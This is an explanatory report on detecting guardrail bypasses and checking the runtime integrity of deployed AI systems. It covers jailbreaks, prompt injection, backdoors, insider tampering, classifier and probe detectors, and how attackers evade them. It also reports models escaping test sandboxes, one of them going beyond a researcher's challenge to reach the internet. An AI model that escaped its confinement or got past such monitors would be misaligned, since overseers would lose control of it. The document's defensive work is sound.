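# Detecting guardrail bypass and verifying the runtime integrity of deployed AI systems

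## What can go wrong between a tested AI system and a running one?

A commercial AI system consists of a trained model and a lot of ordinary software around it. The company that trains the model is the developer, and the company that deploys it is the operator, though one company may be both. They install guardrails, which are controls inside or outside the model that limit what it may say or do. Examples include filters on incoming messages, permission checks, and refusals that the developer trained into the model. The developer and operator test and approve the system before release.

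After testing, protection can fail because someone or something gets past a working guardrail, or because the guardrail is missing, altered, or not running on the traffic in question. Both are called bypasses, because a guardrail that should have stopped something did not. A system has runtime integrity when the model, code and settings it is running are exactly the approved ones, so it has also lost that integrity if the missing guardrail was part of the approved configuration. The difference between the two kinds of failure matters for detection because a filter that is switched off raises no alerts.

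### A refund request, step by step

*Build zero-trust AI agents with Google's Agent Development Kit* (Saboo and Dong, 2026) describes a customer-service agent the two built at Google to try out defences. An agent is an AI system that acts through tools, such as a database or a payment interface. This one reads a customer's request, writes a short program to calculate any deductions, enters the refund in a ledger and returns a receipt. In the test case, a customer with a damaged $149 order demands $10,000 and tries to make the agent reveal secret settings of the machine it runs on. A shop using such an agent might put eight steps between the customer's message and the final record.

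The shop first requires a login, which ties the conversation to one account so that the agent can look up only that customer's orders. Someone can get past the login with a stolen password, or avoid it by using a test address that an engineer left open.

An input filter then screens the message for attempts at manipulation. Attackers can reword a request endlessly. David C, a technical director at the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre, warns in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* against relying on filters that look for known bad phrases. Saboo and Dong's demonstration includes such a phrase list but backs it with firmer limits.

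A filter can also fail to run. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, uses classifiers to block help with biological weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), those classifiers covered none of the traffic on the company's human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access to the platforms and produced about 133 million exchanges. A software flag meant for internal use had switched off the blocking, with no attacker involved.

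The third step is assembly. A program joins the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), the retrieved documents (for a refund, perhaps the order record and the returns policy) and the customer's message into one long text for the model. As David C explains, a language model does not enforce a boundary between instructions and data in that text. It only predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from everything before it, so a sentence in a retrieved document can work as an instruction. Even without hostile text, if someone has edited the system prompt or the program fetches an outdated version, the model receives rules other than the approved ones.

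The model comes next. Its training may lead it to refuse an improper request, but a customer may persuade it to comply. The servers may also be running something different from what the developer tested, as happened by accident with Claude in August and September 2025. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a routing error that sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. The error affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first and, after a routine change in how the company distributed requests among servers, 16% in the worst hour. A misconfiguration on other servers occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, and a compiler bug sometimes removed the most probable next token from consideration. These faults lowered the quality of answers, but Anthropic does not report that they weakened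 any refusal.

An output filter checks the model's reply before the customer sees it. In Saboo and Dong's design, the filter blocks anything that looks like a credit card number or a payment key. A secret in an unfamiliar format could still get through. Every reply on a new chat channel could also go unchecked if engineers connected the channel directly to the model.

A refund has to pass a permission check. The trade publication CMSWire sorts agents' powers into six modes, from reading information to stopping and handing over to a human, and places refunds among the actions that need approval or verification first. Saboo and Dong argue that a line in the system prompt forbidding refunds above the order total cannot replace this check, because an attacker may trick the model into ignoring it. They put the limit in code outside the model. That code can still fail if it relies on the model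 for the order total, because an attacker can trick the model into reporting a false one. An agent whose database account has broad powers may face no check at all. Google's tutorial *Build a Secure Agent with Model Armor and Identity* has developers restrict the agent to customer-service data and keep it out of the administrators' logs.

An agent that handles refunds makes a tool call to write each one to a ledger. Saboo and Dong observe that in most systems with several agents, all of them share one database connection, and nothing ties an entry to the agent that made it. They have each agent sign its own entries. If an intruder later changes a $149 refund to $10,000 in the database, the signature no longer matches and an audit scan raises an alert. Signing doesn't help if a customer tricks the agent into granting $10,000, because the agent would sign the inflated refund and the signature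 would be valid.

The last step is logging. David C recommends logging enough to identify suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full inputs, outputs and tool calls. Attackers usually have to refine an attack, so failed calls may reveal it early. An intruder might erase these log entries, or the system might never record them. The flag that disabled Anthropic's classifiers also disabled the recording of flagged traffic, and The Next Web notes that nobody could find that traffic later without going back to the raw transcripts.

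### Kinds of bypass

A jailbreak is a bypass in which a user's input gets the model to do something its developer forbids. According to Fast Company's *No, McDonald's AI bot didn't go rogue*, users got Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus to produce material unrelated to shopping, some of it dangerous, between late 2025 and early 2026. Jailbreaks differ greatly in the harm they do. Kumari's *Explained* cites Microsoft's advice to judge an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access, and not by the technique alone. A customer who gets free programming help from the refund agent costs the shop very little compared with one who gets $10,000. A draft severity scale that Anthropic published for cybersecurity jailbreaks follows similar reasoning. If a jailbreak gives attackers nothing beyond their existing tools, it is classed as informational and not scored further.

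A prompt injection hides instructions in material that the model reads. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a sentence in a CV telling the recruiter's scoring model to approve it. With the refund agent, the sentence might be in an attached letter or a web page, and the customer might not know about it. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies, meaning that an outsider can use their powers by confusing them. He passes on a design rule that a model processing someone's material should have only that person's privileges. An agent reading mail from strangers would then have no privileged tools to misuse.

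Sources use the terms "jailbreaking" and "prompt injection" loosely. Fast Company counts a user's own typed message as prompt injection, while Blue41, a security group at the Belgian university KU Leuven, treats jailbreaking as the attacker's goal and prompt injection as one way to reach it. The narrower sense of prompt injection is more useful to defenders because it separates what the customer wrote from what the system fetched.

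An agent can also work around its restrictions when no outsider has hidden instructions or tried to defeat a refusal. In July 2026 KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, reported that OpenAI had paused a pre-release model after it escaped an isolated test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. KQED also described an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model, which broke out of an isolated system when a researcher challenged it to, then went beyond the challenge and reached the wider internet. A refund agent might similarly find that a tool it is allowed to use achieves the same result as a forbidden one. An input filter would not catch this, because the customer's message would be innocent.

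The remaining kind is tampering by an insider or a supplier. In February 2025, according to an xAI co-founder, an employee changed the system prompt of the company's chatbot Grok without asking for confirmation, and for a time Grok disregarded sources critical of Elon Musk and Donald Trump. Fortune (2025) reports that users spotted the instruction because xAI left its prompts open for review. Three months later, Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI blamed an unauthorised modification that had circumvented its review of prompt changes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). The company promised extra checks and, in a statement carried by VentureBeat, said it would publish its prompts on GitHub. Publishing the prompts lets outsiders criticise them but does not prove that the servers are using them.

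Suppliers increase the number of people who can interfere with an AI system. The Next Web reports that a few contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and used models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these included Mythos Preview running without its blocking biological classifiers. Tampering can also happen before deployment. Blue41 describes how poisoned training data can plant a backdoor in a model, which a particular keyword in the input later triggers. Bursell's *Security for AI with Confidential Computing* lists more points of attack, including the model while it is being deployed, the model in use, the user's question and the answer being returned.

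### The limits of testing before release

A release test observes only a sample of a guardrail's behaviour. Kumari notes that models can respond differently to similar inputs, so a prompt that fails once may succeed when someone repeats or modifies it. Suppose each attempt at an attack has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of working. A tester who makes 100 attempts has about a 90% chance of seeing no successes (0.999¹⁰⁰). Attackers who make 1,000 attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰).

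More testing reduces the uncertainty but doesn't remove it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), by researchers at Anthropic, reports that testers spent over 1,700 hours attacking a new set of safeguards. No attack produced answers to all eight target questions that were as detailed as an unprotected model's. This is good evidence, but only about one system facing those testers for that long. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research organisation FAR.AI, instead measures how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak each of four leading models. This cost is easier to interpret than a passed test because it accounts for attackers who keep trying.

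Testers may also examine a model when they should examine the deployed system. The Canadian Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026) points out that vendors deploy the same model in distinct AI systems, which have safety layers in addition to the training they all inherit. Its audit of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI therefore tested the deployed products. Similarly, a shop can learn little about its own refund agent from a good safety report on the underlying model.

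Tests also miss surfaces that nobody thought to test. When Anthropic published a risk report in February 2026, its contractor platforms were still running without classifiers. The Next Web quotes Anthropic's later admission that the report had not considered those platforms. The 2025 faults got past benchmarks, safety evaluations and trial releases to small groups, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. In response, Anthropic planned to run quality evaluations continuously on the live systems. Saboo and Dong propose rerunning a shop's guardrail tests automatically whenever someone changes the prompt or the model. That should catch many regressions, but not a switch that someone flips on a live server after the tests have passed.

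### Who needs assurance

The operator sees the most, because it has the system prompt, the permission rules and its own log. But if it rents the model over the internet, it cannot see which model the developer's servers have loaded. Developers cannot see everything either. For example, Anthropic's privacy controls kept its engineers from examining some of the conversations they needed to reproduce the 2025 bugs.

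Customers see little of an AI system beyond its replies. Fast Company reports that Reddit users had to work out that Rufus ran on Claude. Outsiders also have trouble telling a real bypass from a fake one. Screenshots that spread online seemed to show McDonald's support assistant debugging code, but an unnamed source told the magazine that an internal investigation had found no evidence that this had happened. Readers could not check the screenshots or the investigation.

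A regulator depends largely on what companies report. California requires the largest developers to tell the state about critical safety incidents, according to KQED. In Congress, Rep. Casar's office (2026) sent Anthropic a follow-up letter about security incidents the company had disclosed after a review of 141,006 runs. The office still had to ask which models and what period the review covered, and whether the three known incidents were the only ones. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, welcomed the company's candour about its failures, presuming it was not leaving out the worst.

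Bursell, who directs an industry consortium on secure hardware, argues that if you do not trust a machine's owner to leave your program alone, you have no reason to trust the owner's word that the program is protected. His remedy is attestation, in which the hardware signs a statement about the software on the machine.

### Recall, false-positive rate and precision

Anyone who relies on a detector of bypass attempts needs to know how often it misses real attempts and how often it flags harmless conversations. As a hypothetical example, suppose the shop's agent handles 100,000 conversations, 100 of which contain a real attempt.

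| | Real bypass attempt | Harmless conversation |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 90 | 999 |
| **Not flagged** | 10 | 98,901 |

Recall is the share of real attempts that the detector flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, here 999 of 99,900, or 1%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real attempts, here 90 of 1,089, or about 8%. Staff reviewing the alerts would therefore find about eleven false alarms for every real attempt.

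Lowering the false-positive rate to 0.05% would cut the number of false alarms to about 50 and raise precision to 64%. Rates that low seem attainable. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that its system refused 0.05% of production traffic, though some of those refusals were presumably correct, so this is not exactly a false-positive rate. The system combines external classifiers with activation probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal numerical state instead of its text.

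Developers can make a guardrail miss fewer dangerous requests by letting it block more harmless ones, or do the reverse. Anthropic chose the first option for cybersecurity requests to its Claude Fable 5 model by widening what it calls a safety margin.

When Anthropic searched its unfiltered contractor traffic, a Claude model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, according to The Next Web. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate testing exercises. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the testing transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Such a review can show what share of flags are correct (precision), but the share of actual misuse that was flagged (recall) is harder to establish, because any missed cases are among the millions of transcripts that nobody read.

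### Digests and signatures

A digest is a short fingerprint that a cryptographic hash function computes from data. Saboo and Dong use SHA-256, which turns data of any length, from a one-line refund record to a huge file of model parameters, into 256 bits. The same data always give the same digest, while changing a single character gives a different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with a matching digest. To check whether a file has changed, one computes its digest again and compares it with the original. Because even harmless differences change the digest, Saboo and Dong put the fields of each refund record in a fixed order before computing it. However, a digest does not identify who computed it, so an intruder who rewrites a record can store a new digest beside it.

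A digital signature prevents an intruder from altering a record undetected. The signer keeps a private key secret and gives out a matching public key. Software computes the record's digest and uses the private key to turn it into a signature, which anyone with the public key can check. An intruder who alters the record cannot produce a new valid signature without the private key. In Saboo and Dong's production design, that key never leaves a tamper-resistant hardware module. Their local demonstration uses a single shared secret instead, so anyone able to check a record could also forge one, and its records would be weak evidence for a customer or a regulator.

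To trust the refund agent, the operator, the customer and the regulator all need answers to three questions. Did anyone or anything bypass a guardrail? Is the approved system the one that is running? Can others reconstruct the agent's actions from its audit trail, the ordered record of what it did and in what circumstances?

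## How is a bypass attempt recognised in a single exchange?

An exchange is a message to a model and the model's reply. A detector can read the message, any documents or tool results the system added to it, and the reply. If it runs on the same servers as the model, it can also read activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes each token. Some bypass attempts are detectable in only one of these sources. A detector that needs the reply cannot act as early as one that needs only the message.

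### Classifiers that read text

An input classifier examines a message before the model answers it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the one Anthropic used in the first generation of its system of that name, a language model fine-tuned to judge whether a message seeks help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its training examples are generated from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what to permit and what to restrict. For example, the rules permit explaining the properties of household chemicals but not helping to purify restricted ones. A model without safety training writes both permitted and restricted requests and replies, which software then translates, rephrases or recasts in the style of known jailbreaks. The permitted categories were essential for limiting refusals of harmless requests. When a new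 danger appears, the developer can rewrite the rules and generate new examples.

An output classifier reads the reply. Chat services display a reply while the model is still writing it, so a filter that waited for the last word would either delay every reply or act too late. Sharma and colleagues trained their classifier to estimate, after every token, how likely the complete reply is to be harmful. Once the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the reply. During testing, an error in the program that should have stopped flagged replies let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged one.

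Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype that used both classifiers. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on most questions in a dangerous field. In more than 3,000 estimated hours, nobody got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model gives. However, the prototype refused far more often than later versions. A lighter version stopped over 95% of jailbreak attempts in automated tests, compared with 14% for the model alone. It raised refusals in ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and compute use by 23.7%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that participants in a bug-bounty programme did find one universal jailbreak.

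Classifying the request and the reply separately can miss harm, because a reply can look innocent by itself but plainly harmful beside the request that produced it. The second generation, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, solves this with an exchange classifier, which first assesses the request alone, then reassesses it together with the reply as each batch of tokens appears. Testers found fewer serious flaws per attempt than with separate classifiers for requests and replies. But the exchange classifier needed 50% more compute, because a larger model read every reply.

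### Activation probes

An activation probe avoids most of this cost by reusing work that the guarded model has already done. A language model processes text in a stack of layers, and each layer represents every token as a list of thousands of numbers, its activations. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of those numbers and passes it through the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability:

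p = σ(w·x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here x holds the activations at one token, w holds one weight for each activation, and b is a constant. The logit is z = w·x + b. A logit of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a logit of 3 gives 95% and a logit of −3 gives 5%.

To train a probe, engineers run labelled examples through the model, record the activations, and adjust w and b to reduce a penalty, leaving the model unchanged. The penalty is −ln p for a harmful example and −ln(1 − p) for a harmless one, so it is largest when the probe is confidently wrong. *Constitutional Classifiers++* estimates that a probe on every layer of an open model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion.

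The probe produces a score for every token, but the system needs one decision. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, compared several ways of getting from one to the other, using prompts about biological weapons. The simplest is to average over all tokens. Suppose a prompt has 1,000 tokens, of which ten in a row score 0.9 and the rest 0.05. The average is about 0.06, hardly more than a harmless prompt would get. An exponential moving average handles this better:

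EMAₜ = 0.5·sₜ + 0.5·EMAₜ₋₁

Each new value is the average of the current token's score sₜ and the previous value. In the example, the value climbs to almost 0.9 by the tenth suspicious token, whereas a single stray token scoring 0.9 would raise it only to about 0.48. The detector keeps the highest value.

The averaging probe did worse than the smallest separate classifier in the study, which used about 0.6% as much compute as the guarded model. With a moving average, the probe used perhaps 0.1% of the guarded model's compute and performed somewhere between classifiers that used 2% and 9%. Cunningham and colleagues also retrained only the last layer of a copy of the guarded model. This method used about 4% and roughly matched a classifier that used 25%. These figures are illustrative because Anthropic keeps its models' architecture secret. No attacker in the study was trying to defeat the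 probes.

Probes that score a reply as it appears raise another training problem, because the labels describe whole exchanges. Two exchanges may share a harmless opening before one turns harmful. Ordinary training pulls the probe towards "harmful" on one opening and "harmless" on the other, so it learns to give a harmless passage a score of 50%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* instead weights the penalty at each token in proportion to exp(z̄ₜ), where z̄ₜ is the average of the logits over the last 16 tokens. This makes the penalty small when the probe gives a low score to the harmless opening of a harmful exchange, while still heavily penalising false alarms in harmless exchanges. In use, a moving average replaces the 16-token window because it requires the server to store only one number.

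On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier human attacks, a probe trained this way on every layer let roughly 1.4% of attacks succeed. It nearly matched a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, but flagged harmless scientific questions more often.

Anthropic argues that probes are also harder to fool, because an attacker can manipulate a model's output more easily than its internal representations. However, *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) cites research in which attackers who knew about a probe produced inputs whose activations looked harmless.

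### Anthropic's cascade

The production system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* combines a probe with an exchange classifier to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe scores every exchange while the model writes its reply. If the score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, which reads both sides. It then combines the two logits:

z_final = 0.55·z_probe + 0.45·z_classifier

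Suppose the probe gives a logit of 1 (a 73% probability of harm) and the classifier gives −3 (5%). The combined logit is −0.8 (31%), and the system blocks the exchange only if that exceeds its final threshold. The probe's threshold can be low because a false alarm at that stage uses some extra computing but doesn't cause a refusal. OpenAI also uses two stages, but its first only checks whether a conversation touches on a dangerous topic.

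Combining the probe's and the classifier's scores works better than using either alone, because the two tend to make different mistakes. Their rankings of jailbreak attempts agreed less than those of two separate classifiers did.

Anthropic ran the system on live Sonnet 4.5 traffic throughout December 2025 as a shadow deployment, a trial that records verdicts without acting on them. Out of every 100,000 exchanges, about 5,500 went to the second stage and about 50 received a refusal verdict. The paper compares this system with three earlier designs. It counts an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if the attack gets the model to answer more than five of eight dangerous questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

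| Design | Computing overhead (first design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts by testers | Refusals in production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in a cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier in a cascade | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

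The paper reports the new design's computing overhead only in relative terms, as 3.5% of the first-generation design's. Anthropic's announcement gives an absolute figure of roughly 1% extra computing if the system guarded Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. The two figures are consistent, since 3.5% of the first-generation design's 23.7% overhead is about 0.8%.

The size of the drop in refusals depends on the baseline. Anthropic advertises an 87% drop, from 0.38%, the rate Sharma and colleagues reported, to 0.05%. In the paper's own table, the older design refused 0.073% of traffic, which makes the drop about a third. Both intermediate designs refused less traffic than the final one.

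Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and took 30 hours to find its one high-risk vulnerability. A single vulnerability is little to draw conclusions from. If the final system were exactly as vulnerable per attempt as the cascade of two classifiers, testers would still have found at most one flaw about 48% of the time. If it were as vulnerable as the original pair, they would have done so about 12% of the time. However, testers of the two cascades had higher rewards and sample questions to practise on, which should have made flaws easier to find. The tests are therefore good evidence that the final system is no weaker than its predecessors, but weaker evidence that it is stronger.

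Cunningham and colleagues point out that if an attacker can get a low score from a cascade's low-compute first stage, the exchange never reaches the stronger classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers++* acknowledges in a footnote that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-classifier cascade, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

No tester found a universal jailbreak for the final system, but that result dates from January 2026. In May, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reported that a well-resourced attacker could evade Anthropic's deployed biology classifier in 92% to 100% of test queries on three Claude models, with little loss of capability. In August, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) found no universal jailbreaks for the newer Claude Fable 5 or for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but many for Grok 4.5 and Gemini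 3.1 Pro. To count as universal, a jailbreak had to succeed more than 75% of the time in at least one field. The leaderboard tests each model's safeguards together, so it cannot show how much of the difference between models comes from classifiers.

### Probes for very long inputs

Google DeepMind has put probes into production for Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes the research behind them, which used Gemini 2.5 Flash and examined only inputs. Harmless requests about cybersecurity often resemble harmful ones. For example, someone may ask how a famous data breach happened or want their own code checked for vulnerabilities.

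Long prompts were the main difficulty, because Gemini accepts about a million tokens and a harmful request may occupy a few lines between whole code repositories. A linear probe that averaged over all tokens missed 99% of attacks in such prompts. The moving average that Cunningham and colleagues favoured missed only 1.7%, but it flagged 13.6% of harmless long prompts. Its score is the highest value the average reaches, and a longer text is more likely to contain a misleading passage that raises it.

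The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected takes a weighted average over each window of ten tokens, using weights learned in training, and keeps the highest average. It missed 3.0% of attacks in long prompts and flagged 1.2% of harmless ones, although its training examples were all short. A different probe trained on long prompts gave similar overall results but took 22 times the resources to train.

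Google's cascade clears prompts with very low probe scores and flags those with very high ones. A separately prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash classifies the remaining 8% or so. This combination had a lower measured error than the probe or Gemini alone, though the error bars are wide. In Anthropic's cascade, a high probe score always triggers a second check instead of flagging the prompt immediately.

That error is a weighted average in which Kramár and colleagues counted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks, because attacks are rare. The selected probe had a weighted error of only 2.6%, but it missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns and 42% of those that another model had disguised as part of a story. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to do the same job, missed 14% and 21% respectively. Kramár and colleagues say that their methods do not significantly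 reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

### Prompt injection in retrieved material

The detectors described so far look for requests that are dangerous whoever makes them. But a prompt injection may contain an ordinary request, such as forwarding a file or paying a bill. A note telling colleagues to bring a laptop to a workshop is an instruction but not an injection, because it does not direct the agent away from its user's request. Kale and Vishwanath observe that agents read a great deal of text like this.

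The defence that needs the least compute is a small classifier that screens each tool result before the agent reads it. If the classifier flags a result, the system drops it or stops the task. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tested fifteen such detectors on two collections of simulated agent tasks, AgentDojo and τ-bench. To get tool results that were certainly harmless, Liu ran the tool calls that solve each task, without a model or an attacker. Liu then planted attacks in the data, ran the same calls again and labelled every result that changed as injected. A third collection, BIPIA, plants instructions in emails, tables and programming answers.

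The table shows four of the detectors and a general-purpose model that Liu asked to judge each result against the user's request. The second column uses each detector's default setting. The other columns show the share of injections caught when the threshold allows 1% of harmless cases to be flagged.

| Detector | Harmless AgentDojo results flagged | Caught: AgentDojo | Caught: τ-bench | Caught: BIPIA |
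|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M), from Meta | 0.6% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B as judge | not given | 55.3% | 78.3% | 8.3% |

PIGuard would be the obvious choice for a buyer who looked only at BIPIA, but it flags 29.5% of harmless tool results in AgentDojo. Since a task may involve several tool results and one false alarm can stop it, this rate would block 59.8% of the tasks. In one task, the user asks a banking agent to change a password and pay a bill. PIGuard gives the password tool's two-word confirmation the maximum score of 1.00, and the bill goes unpaid.

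Liu traces the difference to training. PIGuard's training data included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. It also included most of the attack instructions that Liu planted in τ-bench, but only as short prompts. PIGuard detected those instructions inside tool results no more often than ones absent from its training data (52.1% against 55.8%). Liu found no overlap between the Horizon-Labs detector's training data and any of the three collections, but its developers had trained it on inputs that looked like an agent's. Operators choosing a detector should therefore test it on results from their own tools. Even the good scores are upper limits, because the attacks were fixed in advance and Liu chose each threshold using the same harmless cases he tested it on.

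Small dedicated detectors are still useful alongside large models. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested injection detectors on web pages and scored them by F1, which combines precision and recall. A dedicated detector with 0.8 billion parameters scored 93 to 98 out of 100, depending on how it received the page. Claude Opus 5.5, which had the fewest false alarms of the frontier models, scored 84 to 87. The paper also found that in 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection while carrying out a task, the same model had flagged it as an attack in a separate test. An agent that can spot injections when asked therefore still needs a separate check.

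Probes can also screen tool results, and Anthropic uses them this way across many of its products, according to Kale and Vishwanath. The usual test measures how well a probe distinguishes the moment an injection arrives from the other moments in conversations that contain an attack. Scores are often close to 1 on AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless case (0.5 is chance). But Kale and Vishwanath got 0.91 to 0.98 without any activations, using seven numbers that described only the position in the conversation and the lengths of the texts, so a high score may not show that a probe recognises the attack itself. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) had raised the same suspicion in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, about an agent that operates a computer from screenshots.

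Kale and Vishwanath tested what the probes had learned by pairing each attack with a clean twin, the same moment in the same task without the injection. They also wrote look-alikes, which put a harmless notice in the attack's formatting. Across six open models, standard probes flagged a median of 80% of the twins and 98% of the look-alikes. Adding such cases to the training data as examples of harmless text, with the classifier held constant, cut false alarms on twins from 59% to 17% and on look-alikes from 95% to 11%. The retrained probe still caught 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent.

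In applications that were not in its training data, the probe still raised few false alarms, but at the default threshold it flagged only 58% of attacks written as plain text. The standard probe flagged 95% of these attacks, but it also flagged most harmless instructions. An operator who adds a new tool to an agent may therefore need to retrain the probe or at least reset its threshold.

An agent can continue its task after an alert. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) describes a system that inserts a passage at the start of the model's reasoning when the probe raises an alert, and the agent then continues.

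Some designers instead try to limit the damage from injections that detectors miss. In *AGENTSYS* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), a separate worker agent reads each tool result and returns only values that fit a fixed format. The main agent never reads the original text, so an injection cannot stay in its memory and influence every later step. Isolation alone held the attack success rate on AgentDojo to 2.2%, and further checks reduced it to 0.8%. The agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as an undefended one (64.4% against 63.5%).

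### Changes from layer to layer

A classifier or probe learns from examples of attacks, so it may miss a kind that its developers did not anticipate. An alternative is to learn what normal operation looks like and flag departures from it. Early filters did this with text by measuring how improbable an input was under a language model, but an attack written in fluent prose can be as probable as ordinary text. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2026) applies the idea to activations.

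Their method looks at the last token of the input and computes how its activations change from each layer to the next. If δᵢ is the change in the i-th activation, and mᵢ and dᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of that change over 200 harmless examples, the layer's anomaly score is

s = √ Σᵢ ((δᵢ − mᵢ) / dᵢ)²

A change in an activation counts for more if that activation normally varies little. The method then combines the scores of all the layers into one distance from normal, accounting for which layers tend to vary together. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the system returns a safe standard message before the model produces any tokens. The calculation adds less than 0.1% to the running time and requires no examples of attacks.

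Min and colleagues tested it on four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. It flagged 92% to 100% of one well-known family of role-play jailbreaks and 62% to 100% of two other kinds. It caught every injection written in ordinary language, but as few as 43% of malicious code snippets when the agent's task was also about code. With backdoors planted during training, an average of 0.7% to 4.2% of attacks got through, depending on the model. Those averages exclude two compromised models that misbehaved even without the trigger, where about 77% of attacks got through. Including them raises the average for Llama 3 from 4.2% to 9.4%.

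The false-positive rate is the larger obstacle to using the method as a filter. It was 12% to 16% in the backdoor tests and reached 22% in the jailbreak tests. At 12% to 16%, a shop with 99,900 harmless conversations would block about 12,000 to 16,000 of them. The rate might be tolerable for a first stage that only passes flagged cases on for further checks, although Min and colleagues did not test the method in that role. The harmless examples also have to resemble the system's real work, since a general set did not generalise to email or programming.

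Min and colleagues also tested an attacker who had full knowledge of the detector and trained backdoors to evade it. In the hardest setting, one of the three backdoors evaded detection 76.5% of the time, while the other two did so less than 17% of the time.

Like any probe, the method needs the model's activations. The developer can access these, and so can an operator that hosts an open model on its own machines. A company that uses a model through an API receives only text, so it must rely on its own text classifiers and whatever internal detectors the developer runs.

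## How far can a detector's score be trusted?

In the shop example, one conversation in a thousand contained a bypass attempt. On a large public service the share may be far smaller, and precision falls with it even if the detector stays the same. Suppose a service handles 10 million exchanges a day, of which 100 are bypass attempts. A detector with 95% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.1% flags 95 of the attempts and about 10,000 harmless exchanges, so its precision is about 1%.

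Before the detector runs, the odds that a given exchange is a bypass attempt are 1 to 99,999. A flag multiplies those odds by the recall divided by the false-positive rate, here 0.95/0.001 = 950, raising them to about 1 to 105. For a flagged exchange to have an even chance of being an attempt, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.001%. Few tests are large enough to measure a rate that low. With 1,000 harmless prompts, even a detector with a 0.1% false-positive rate has a 37% chance of raising no false alarms.

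A cascade raises precision by running a second check on flagged exchanges. Suppose the second stage has 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. If the two stages err independently, the second stage keeps an average of 85.5 of the 95 real attempts and 100 of the 10,000 false alarms. Precision rises to about 46%, while overall recall falls to 85.5%.

### Stages that make the same mistakes

The assumption that the two stages make independent errors is a strong one. An engineer may measure a 1% false-positive rate for the second stage on ordinary traffic, but in deployment that stage receives only the exchanges that the first stage flagged. The harmless ones among them are those that look most like attacks, such as a nurse's question about lethal doses. Two detectors that share training data or were built from similar models are likely to wrongly flag the same harmless exchanges.

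| | Real attempts flagged | Harmless exchanges flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 95 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Both stages, independent errors | 85.5 | 100 | 46% |
| Both stages, if the second flags 20% of the false alarms it receives | 85.5 | 2,000 | 4% |

An operator can avoid this surprise by measuring the second stage on exchanges that the first has already flagged.

Shared mistakes barely affect recall in this arrangement, because recall must lie between 85% and 90% however the errors overlap. They matter much more when a system blocks an exchange if either of two detectors flags it, as with separate filters on the message and the reply. Suppose the message filter misses 5% of attacks and the reply filter misses 10%. If their errors are independent, 0.5% of attacks get past both. That rises to 5% if the reply filter misses every attack that the message filter misses.

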